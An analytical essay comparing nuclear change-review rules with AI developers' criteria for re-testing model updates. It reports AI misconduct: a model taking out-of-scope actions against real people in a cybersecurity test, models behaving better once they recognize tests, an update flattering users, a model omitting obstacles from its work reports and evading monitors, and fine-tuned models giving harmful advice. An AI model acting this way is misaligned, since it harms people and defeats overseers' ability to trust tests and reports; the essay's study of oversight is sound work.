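| Former head of Region IV | Thought the NRC should require one for major components | Reviewers would have asked the right questions |
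| Former deputy head of Region IV | Yes, in hindsight | The NRC would not have approved the design |
| Deputy head of Region IV in 2014 | No, based on what inspectors had checked | Doubtful |
| Acting director of reactor regulation | Could not tell | No |
| Deputy executive director | Gave no clear answer | Possibly |

The former deputy head of Region IV argued that the change met criterion 2 because the fast flow and weak supports more than minimally increased the likelihood of a tube failure. Criterion 5, which covers new types of accident, might also have applied. The Nuclear Energy Institute's example of a new type of accident is several tubes bursting at once, and eight of Unit 3's tubes failed a pressure test.

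Other NRC staff thought it would be unfair to penalize Edison for a flaw it had not known about. Region IV never settled the question, because a separate investigation into whether Edison had deliberately broken the rule was still open and Friends of the Earth had raised the same issue in its petition. The NRC had not ruled on the petition when the inspector general reported. In 2015, Dapas and colleagues accepted the inspectors' conclusion that Edison's decision was consistent with the rule.

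The physical change did not appear to need an amendment when Edison assessed it, because the flow speeds it had at the time made the new generators look at least as reliable as the old ones. The correct speeds showed that an amendment was clearly needed, and no sensible company that knew them would have installed the generators. A licensee applies the criteria to its own engineering results, so an error that makes a change look safe can also make it look exempt from review. The former head of Region IV said of a licensee's design inputs that "if they say the right things, it will pass 50.59".

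### Would the NRC have caught the error?

With an amendment, NRC specialists would have reviewed the design before installation. The design allowed steam to make up as much as 95 percent of the volume of the mixture flowing past the tubes, while no other plant exceeded 90 percent. The former head of Region IV did not expect the specialists to verify the whole design, but he thought they would have noticed this figure and wanted to know why San Onofre was an outlier.

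The deputy head of Region IV in 2014 was skeptical. He said that if a licensee describes its model and reports a result, the NRC may simply accept the result, and that reviewers would not find a mistake in the model or its inputs. The acting director of reactor regulation also doubted that Edison's analysis would have led reviewers to anticipate the vibration.

NRC reviewers would probably have overlooked the missing adjustment in FIT-III, as the skeptics say, but they could have stopped the project without finding it. The 95 percent figure was unusual enough to question without rerunning the model, and Edison would have had to answer in writing. Edison's own staff already doubted FIT-III, and those doubts would have been harder to set aside if the NRC had been asking about the same results.

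The NRC also had the skills to check the flow independently. After the leak, one of its researchers ran a separate model of the generators and found inconsistencies with the design model. This is limited evidence that prior review would have caught the problem, because he was already trying to explain a damaged generator. Reviewers with a routine application might never have run their own model.

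Public notice might also have helped, because Friends of the Earth could have requested a hearing and brought in its own experts before the generators were installed. But it would have had to raise a specific technical dispute without access to much of Mitsubishi's proprietary data.

On balance, a review would have had a fair chance of stopping the design, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard. In the 2009 inspection, NRC staff spent days on the project's paperwork without noticing its weaknesses.

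Dapas and colleagues defended the rule on different grounds, arguing that licensees must verify designs under separate quality assurance requirements, not under 50.59. They therefore considered the faults in Edison's paperwork "tangential" to the cause of the leak. They describe the rule correctly, and better paperwork alone would probably not have saved the generators. But their argument doesn't answer the critics' main complaint that the rule let Edison avoid a review that might have saved them.

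The NRC's record with other plants is a better defense. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and only six had done so with an amendment. A former director of reactor regulation said the agency had not had a problem with the other replacements. He also thought the San Onofre leak had little safety significance, since the operators shut the reactor down as intended. But the special inspection team called the loss of tube strength "a serious safety issue".

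The former head of Region IV proposed excluding major parts of the reactor's cooling system from the change rule, so that replacing them would always require an amendment. This would have required a review of San Onofre's replacement generators without adding much work, because plants replace such parts so rarely. It would also have required dozens of reviews of generators that turned out to be sound, but those seem justified for a component so expensive and so hard to fix once installed.

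### What the NRC changed

The NRC rejected that idea. Dapas and colleagues concluded in March 2015 that the rule was still adequate for large and complex components, and that the need for approval should not depend on a component's size. Their review did identify 17 actions for the agency, several of which concerned 50.59:

- The NRC would warn licensees about the misleading passage on methods in NEI 96-07, which Edison had quoted in its evaluation. This led to the clarification that took effect in 2019.
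- It would remind licensees to address every relevant change to the safety analysis report in their screenings, and make clear that a hand calculation can count as a method of evaluation.
- It would train inspectors in the change rule and consider revising their procedures for major modifications.
- It would give project managers clearer instructions for reviewing updates to safety analysis reports and licensees' summaries of changes.

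Other actions dealt more directly with the cause of the leak. The NRC planned to work with the industry on better standards for steam generators and to have inspectors flag major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before operation. The NRC reported in *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) that work on many of the actions had already begun.

The expert examinations were probably the most useful of these reforms, because they could let a specialist examine a design while there was still time to change it. But the NRC did not set aside more time for routine inspections under 50.59. The former deputy head of Region IV had complained that the procedure for inspecting a steam generator replacement allowed 350 hours, of which only about 60 were for the design. Dapas and colleagues saw no need for more routine hours and noted that regional offices could request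 extra time for a particularly complex change. Less than two years after their review, the NRC halved the dedicated inspection of changes.

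## How AI developers decide which model updates need new safety work

When an AI developer changes a released model, it decides whether the change needs new safety work largely under criteria it wrote itself, whereas Southern California Edison had to justify its new steam generators against criteria that the NRC had written. The developer's criteria are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

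Many updates come from post-training, which is further training after the large initial run, for example to improve a model's coding or make its responses more polite. Others change only the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or the filters that block dangerous requests. Testing for severe dangers can take weeks and involve outside experts, so developers don't repeat all of it for every update.

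### From numerical triggers to judgment

The early frameworks had numerical triggers for new tests. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for them whenever a model's "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic ran a comprehensive round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had built up.

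Anthropic's testing interval was originally three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The lapse was trivial, but the company could identify it only because the policy set a specific deadline.

Computing power also became a less reliable measure of a model's risk as developers learned to improve models without much larger training runs. When OpenAI replaced the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it gave more frequent releases as a reason for building tests it could run at scale.

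Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has no numerical trigger for retesting a modified model. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest ones it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks by automating research or acting against the company's intentions. The policy does not define "significantly" in either case.

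Google, the parent of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes its test for updates in more detail. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it fully assesses each new frontier model, meaning one of its most capable, before the first release outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment if it meets both of these conditions:

- It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
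- Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google checks for the first condition after rounds of post-training, using the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks. It may run a lighter, automated version of its danger tests to check for the second.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any new or updated release that might plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address. The company's examples include new frontier models, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones.

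The word "unexpectedly" is awkward because OpenAI has to test an update to learn whether its gains are larger than expected. Easy-to-run automated tests are a sensible solution, but they can find only the capabilities they measure.

OpenAI may soon replace this framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of post-training, while it strengthened its safeguards.

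### How the triggers compare with nuclear screening

A nuclear screener cannot dismiss an adverse effect because it is small, whereas Google's conditions make the size of a change part of the first decision. If Google's staff conclude that an update is better at chemistry but not by enough to matter, they can end the review at that step, and the framework does not commit Google to publishing their reasons.

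Google has a practical reason not to require a full assessment for every increase in capability. Nearly all changes to a nuclear plant screen out because they don't affect its safety functions. But most model updates are meant to increase capability, which the frameworks treat as the main danger, so hardly any would screen out under such a rule.

Google's framework is stricter than 10 CFR 50.59 about small changes that add up. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then updates it four times in a year, and each update adds 4 points to its score on a test of virology knowledge. Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the fourth update counts as a gain of 16 points. Under 50.59, the baseline would move after every update, so the fourth would look like an unimportant gain of 4 points.

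Anthropic relies on scheduled Risk Reports to cover small model updates, since each report must include whatever models are public at the time. A report's cutoff may be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after the first, so an update released just after the first cutoff could wait about seven months. If Anthropic withdrew the update before the next cutoff, the next report would not have to cover it.

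These triggers mostly concern capability. An update can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, by weakening a filter or changing how the model behaves. Anthropic partly covers this by promising to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. Such reporting is much like a nuclear licensee's summary of changes, which also reaches the regulator after the changes are in place. OpenAI's wording covers major changes in the conditions of use, and Google reviews significant revisions to its written case that a dangerous model is safe enough. But none of the three companies has published a list of protective features that always require a closer look when an update affects them.

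### Who decides and what outsiders can see

| Developer | What prompts new safety work | Who decides | What the framework commits it to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a "significantly more capable" model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and separate analyses, with some redactions |
| Google (April 2026) | A new frontier model, or a later version that meets both conditions | An unnamed "governance function" approves the risk | No regular report on each assessment |
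| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new frontier model, changed conditions of use, or an unexpectedly large gain | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards with new frontier models |

All three companies leave the decision to their own staff. Anthropic has the most elaborate internal checks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

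These checks make it harder for one executive to hide a problem. They are less useful for an update that nobody thought was significant, because the board and employees would have no separate analysis to read.

Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds and poses a serious, uncontrolled risk. It also publishes documents about its models, separately from its framework. OpenAI planned to publish its capability and safeguard reports with each new model launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The article also noted reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

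Developers have acknowledged how much judgment these decisions require. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a new model is clearly more capable than a named older one still takes judgment, but outsiders have a specific comparison to dispute.

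### California and New York

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) has been in force since January 2026 and applies to frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. If the first training run used 9×10²⁵ operations and later updates used 2×10²⁵, the total would be 1.1×10²⁶, and the updates would have made the model a frontier model.

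California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for how much a model must change to count as substantially modified. The report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

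The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Google does this with its two conditions, so whether California requires Google to publish a report on an update depends partly on what Google believes about the update's risks.

A developer can also change its definition without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A nuclear licensee can argue about what "minimal" means, but it cannot rewrite the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59.

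The law limits this freedom. A large developer must follow its published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An unreasonably narrow definition would also be public, so others could criticize it.

Even when a developer decides that an update is substantial, California requires only disclosure, not state approval. The developer must summarize the assessments it made under its own framework, so the summary could be thin if the framework called for little testing. The legislature intended this light approach. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

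The language is close to what Anthropic had earlier proposed for a federal law. Developers would publish system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards) and update them if they substantially modified the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. That history helps explain why the laws leave so much to the frameworks.

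New York's version is nearly identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same undefined phrase, but it requires large developers to describe their methods "in detail", which California does not. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and includes a section on rulemaking, so New York may be able to define a substantial modification later without passing another law.

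### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test applies to systems in uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. The act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models do not use it.

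The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a computing threshold for general-purpose models, but it applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes legally responsible as a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines treat later work by the original developer as part of the same model's life, however much computing power it uses, and the developer's duties continue throughout that life.

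The main test for a developer's own updates is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting those risks. Further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer can all have this effect. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

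Google's second condition closely follows this wording. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code also requires lighter tests at suitable points in a model's life, and a full risk assessment before release and before any update to the report. The developer chooses when to run the lighter tests.

The European approach is stricter than California's because it covers changes to tools and use as well as training, and because a regulator can dispute a developer's judgment about "reasonable grounds." The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. The Commission could start enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, by requesting information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Still, the developer is the first to decide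 whether its justification has been undermined, and the AI Office may not hear about an update that the developer considers harmless.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

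OpenAI published an explanation of the update on May 2, titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers as an extra training signal. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

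The update had gone through OpenAI's normal checks. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behavior was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the automated tests and the trial had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision.

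OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. Its tests for severe dangers such as bioweapons were meant for models that might be at the frontier, and they probably would not have found this problem anyway. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the numerical results were good, and to announce all changes, including those it thought were subtle.

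As with Millstone's line detection system, a set of improvements hid the loss of a protection. OpenAI could have compared the update with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, which already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. If the company had required its staff to list every behavior in that document that the new training signal might affect, someone would have had a reason to ask about flattery. It is less clear whether a test could then have measured it reliably.

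The withdrawal shows that AI developers can reverse a change more easily than nuclear licensees can. OpenAI could start restoring the old version within days, whereas Edison could not put its old steam generators back. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, so the bad update reached many of them even in a few days.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. In a new framework published the next day, OpenAI said it planned to release safety reports with its frontier models.

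GPT-4.1 was clearly more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it solved 54.6 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, compared with 33.2 percent for GPT-4o. It could also take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, roughly eight times as many as GPT-4o.

When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, Heidecke defended the decision by arguing that GPT-4.1 did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had released two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI also launched a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

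His argument makes sense for severe dangers. If o3 could not help someone build a weapon, a weaker model probably couldn't either. But the argument is less convincing for other harms, because a weaker model can still be easier to trick or behave worse in long conversations. It also depends on the choice of baseline, since the new model was a big step up from GPT-4o but no step up from o3. A nuclear licensee cannot choose its baseline in this way because it is tied to its own safety analysis report.

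Anthropic's current policy has the same feature, since it compares a new model with the most capable one the company has already analyzed. This is a reasonable way to save effort, as long as the older analysis covers the newer model's uses and safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that safety reports were voluntary and that each company decided when to publish one. That is no longer entirely true in California, but the state's law would apply to a model like GPT-4.1 only if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

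### Grok's standing instructions

Both OpenAI cases involved new training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had serious trouble in 2025 with changes that did not alter the model's weights. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X, where its behavior depends heavily on its standing instructions.

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions to require a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

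Less than two months later, another change caused a worse failure. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to be less cautious, including by not shying away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software that fed instructions to Grok, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. The faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours. One was to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which led it to copy extremist users.

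The two failures had different causes. The May change was unauthorized, so a rule for deciding which updates need safety work would not have applied until someone noticed the change, much like the early fuel offloads at Millstone. xAI presented the July change as a faulty product update. Better control over who could edit the instructions would not have been enough to stop it, because someone had to test what the new instructions did.

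Triggers based on computing power or post-training would have missed both changes. It is also unclear whether California would treat new instructions as a substantial modification of the model, because a developer could argue that the model itself had not changed. Even if the developer lost that argument, the risk summaries that large developers must publish concern catastrophes, and offensive posts fall far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

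### A dispute over OpenAI's own wording

An early dispute under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated it as its first model to reach High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or undermining the company's control over it.

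OpenAI denied this. According to Fortune, the company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

OpenAI's narrower reading may be what it originally meant, and a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to evade control. But OpenAI had published the ambiguous sentence, and it offered the narrower reading to defend a release it wanted to make. The nuclear industry and the NRC had a similar dispute in 2000 over what counted as a design function, and the NRC's commissioners settled the meaning for every plant. California's attorney general can sue a developer for not following its framework, but the law does not assign any agency to decide what a framework means before the developer relies on it.

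## Whether a model update can be judged against fixed criteria

A regulator could prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex by writing the criteria itself, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. The AI developer's staff would still have to apply them, with weaker versions of the information and methods that nuclear engineers use. Nuclear engineers can apply the NRC's criteria because they have a safety analysis report that describes the existing plant, drawings that show what a new part connects to, and usually a way to calculate or estimate the effect of a change.

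### What a system card leaves out

An AI model's system card is the closest thing it has to a safety analysis report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's main model as of September. It reports how well the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), how it behaved in simulated workplaces, and which danger thresholds it reached. It also describes the safeguards around the model.

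OpenAI says little in the card about how the model produces this behavior. Nobody knows which part of a model makes it refuse to help with a weapon, so no developer could explain that in a card. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have tried to supply the missing description. Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating bad behavior. The team's new tools can translate some of a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to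 be a main line of defense. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from full reverse engineering.

A nuclear screener can rule out a safety effect from a smaller office boiler by checking that the boiler doesn't heat the pipes to an emergency pump. Nobody can make the equivalent check on a model's weights without a description of how they produce the model's behavior, so the developer has to test the behavior instead.

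The test results in a card are also an unstable baseline. Within four weeks of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected some health results because of a misconfigured test and updated several of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards generally can't be compared with the new ones. A developer that compared a new model's score with an old card could make the same mistake as the licensee that used different computer models to calculate the dose before and after a change.

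AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plant operators because they can keep the old model and run both versions through the same test. OpenAI did part of this in September when it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated alignment tests to the system card. The best baseline for an update is therefore probably a stored copy of the previous version. The copy has to include the instructions, tools and filters around the model, since these also affect what it does.

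### Narrow training with broad effects

Even with a good baseline, the developer has to decide what to test. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of specialized examples, can change a model's answers on subjects the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity.

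This effect, called emergent misalignment, occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Researchers have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice about many subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three fine-tuned versions of a model, one each for medicine, finance and sports, gave misaligned answers. Each version gave eight answers to each of 168 questions from outside its training subject. The rate was 26.8 percent for the medical version, 27.3 percent for the sports version and 34.5 percent for the finance version.

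Domingues and colleagues ran a larger comparison with eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 13 sets of training examples. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, before and after fine-tuning, and left out questions on the training subject. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so the bad answers caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself.

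They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could behave badly in quite different ways. A criterion based on one overall score could therefore miss an update that made a model less abusive but more deceptive. The rates also depend heavily on the questions, which AI model grades the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, so a regulator would have to set all three in advance.

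*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to replicate the effect and found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models. The effect may also be partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted some of the variation in its answers afterward. If this worked reliably for commercial models, developers could use it for rough screening.

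Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, which a developer would normally avoid. The results for the control models suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on good answers is much safer. But developers don't always recognize a bad training signal, as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update showed. Some researchers have also produced emergent misalignment with examples that each looked harmless. So a developer can't screen out an update just because it trained the model only on code.

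### How many test runs a small increase takes

The draft industry guide for the nuclear rule lets the frequency of an accident rise by up to 10 percent without approval. If a regulator gave AI developers the same allowance, and the old version of a model did something harmful in 1.0 percent of test runs, the new version could do it in up to 1.1 percent without approval.

To tell these two rates apart, the developer needs enough runs that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

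n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so an unchanged model would appear to have changed once in 20 comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the developer would detect a real increase of this size four times out of five. For 1.0 and 1.1 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0208 ÷ 0.000001, or about 163,000 runs of each version.

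| Rate in the old version | Runs per version to detect a 10 percent rise | Runs per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15,000 | 200 |
| 1 percent | 163,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.6 million | 23,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 16 million | 235,000 |

The second column is discouraging, but the third is much more practical. The nuclear guide's allowance for equipment failure is a factor of two, and a developer could check whether any behavior that isn't extremely rare has doubled in frequency.

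People can easily read too much into small differences. Suppose a developer tests whether a model would use files from outside its sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it. The old version does so in 3.3 percent of runs and the new version in 3.1 percent. The developer would need about 120,000 runs of each version to tell those rates apart. With 1,000 runs each, each rate would be uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points, more than five times the difference between them. If the old version's rate had been 40 percent, a few dozen runs would show that the new version did better.

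Many important tests are small because each run is long and complicated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 percent. With 43 runs of a newer model, AISI could reliably detect an improvement only if the rate fell to about 2 percent.

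Testing many behaviors makes the problem worse. If a developer checked 100 behaviors at the 5 percent significance level, about five would appear to have changed even if the model were identical. A stricter level would prevent most of these false alarms, but detecting a rise in one behavior's rate from 1.0 to 1.1 percent would then take about 390,000 runs of each version.

If a developer needed approval only when its tests showed a statistically significant increase, it could usually avoid approval by running very few tests. By contrast, under the NRC's screening guidance, any doubt about an adverse effect counts in favor of writing an evaluation. To prevent this kind of avoidance, an AI rule would have to require developers to show that any increase was below the allowance.

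### Models that recognize tests

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct for a model behaving differently in tests than in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 percent of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, considered whether it might be in an alignment test. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, so the figure does not measure how far off the test results are.

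There is some evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits and judged that recognizing a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave almost no estimate of whether this made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much.

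*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. peralice gave a task that tempts models to cheat to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. It took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate was 57 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice called the results very tentative. Still, the added line changed Fable 5.2's rate by 27 points, far more than the tenth of a point between 1.0 and 1.1 percent.

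A model update can appear to reduce misbehavior when the new version is only better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the cases it recognizes as tests and 20 percent of all others. If the old version recognizes half of its tests, its measured rate is 11 percent. If the new version recognizes 90 percent of them, its measured rate is 3.8 percent, although both versions misbehave equally often in real use. The comparison would be fair only if both versions recognized tests equally often, and ordinary training may prevent that. OpenAI found that as training to improve capabilities continued, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen.

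Nuclear engineers rarely face this problem, since a pump doesn't pump harder because an inspector is watching.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when they studied the July incident, but they disagree on whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized they were being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, said GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, given the model's ability to recognize tests.

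Bad test results are still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think the setting is simulated. A test can therefore give a developer good reason to conclude that an update made a model worse, but much weaker reason to conclude that it did not.

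That may be too pessimistic for some tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that existing methods of overseeing AI largely work for today's systems. But the experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from a model produce meaningful evidence, and a rule like 50.59 would probably depend on such scenarios for its most serious cases.

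### GPT-6.2 Astra against the eight criteria

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the main safety changes, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces them with comments.

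The nuclear criteria must be translated before they can be applied to a model update. In the version below, an accident becomes a serious harm that the previous system card covers, and equipment becomes a safeguard, such as a filter, a monitor or the model's training to refuse. A barrier limit becomes a written setting for a safeguard, and a method of evaluation becomes a model test.

| Criterion for a model update | What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2 Astra | Is the criterion met? |
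|---|---|---|
| 1. A known harm becomes more than minimally more frequent | More likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work; similar on most other alignment tests | Worse, but by an uncertain amount |
| 2. A safeguard becomes more than minimally more likely to fail | Better at evading monitors in some tests; weaker against jailbreaks before a fix | Probably |
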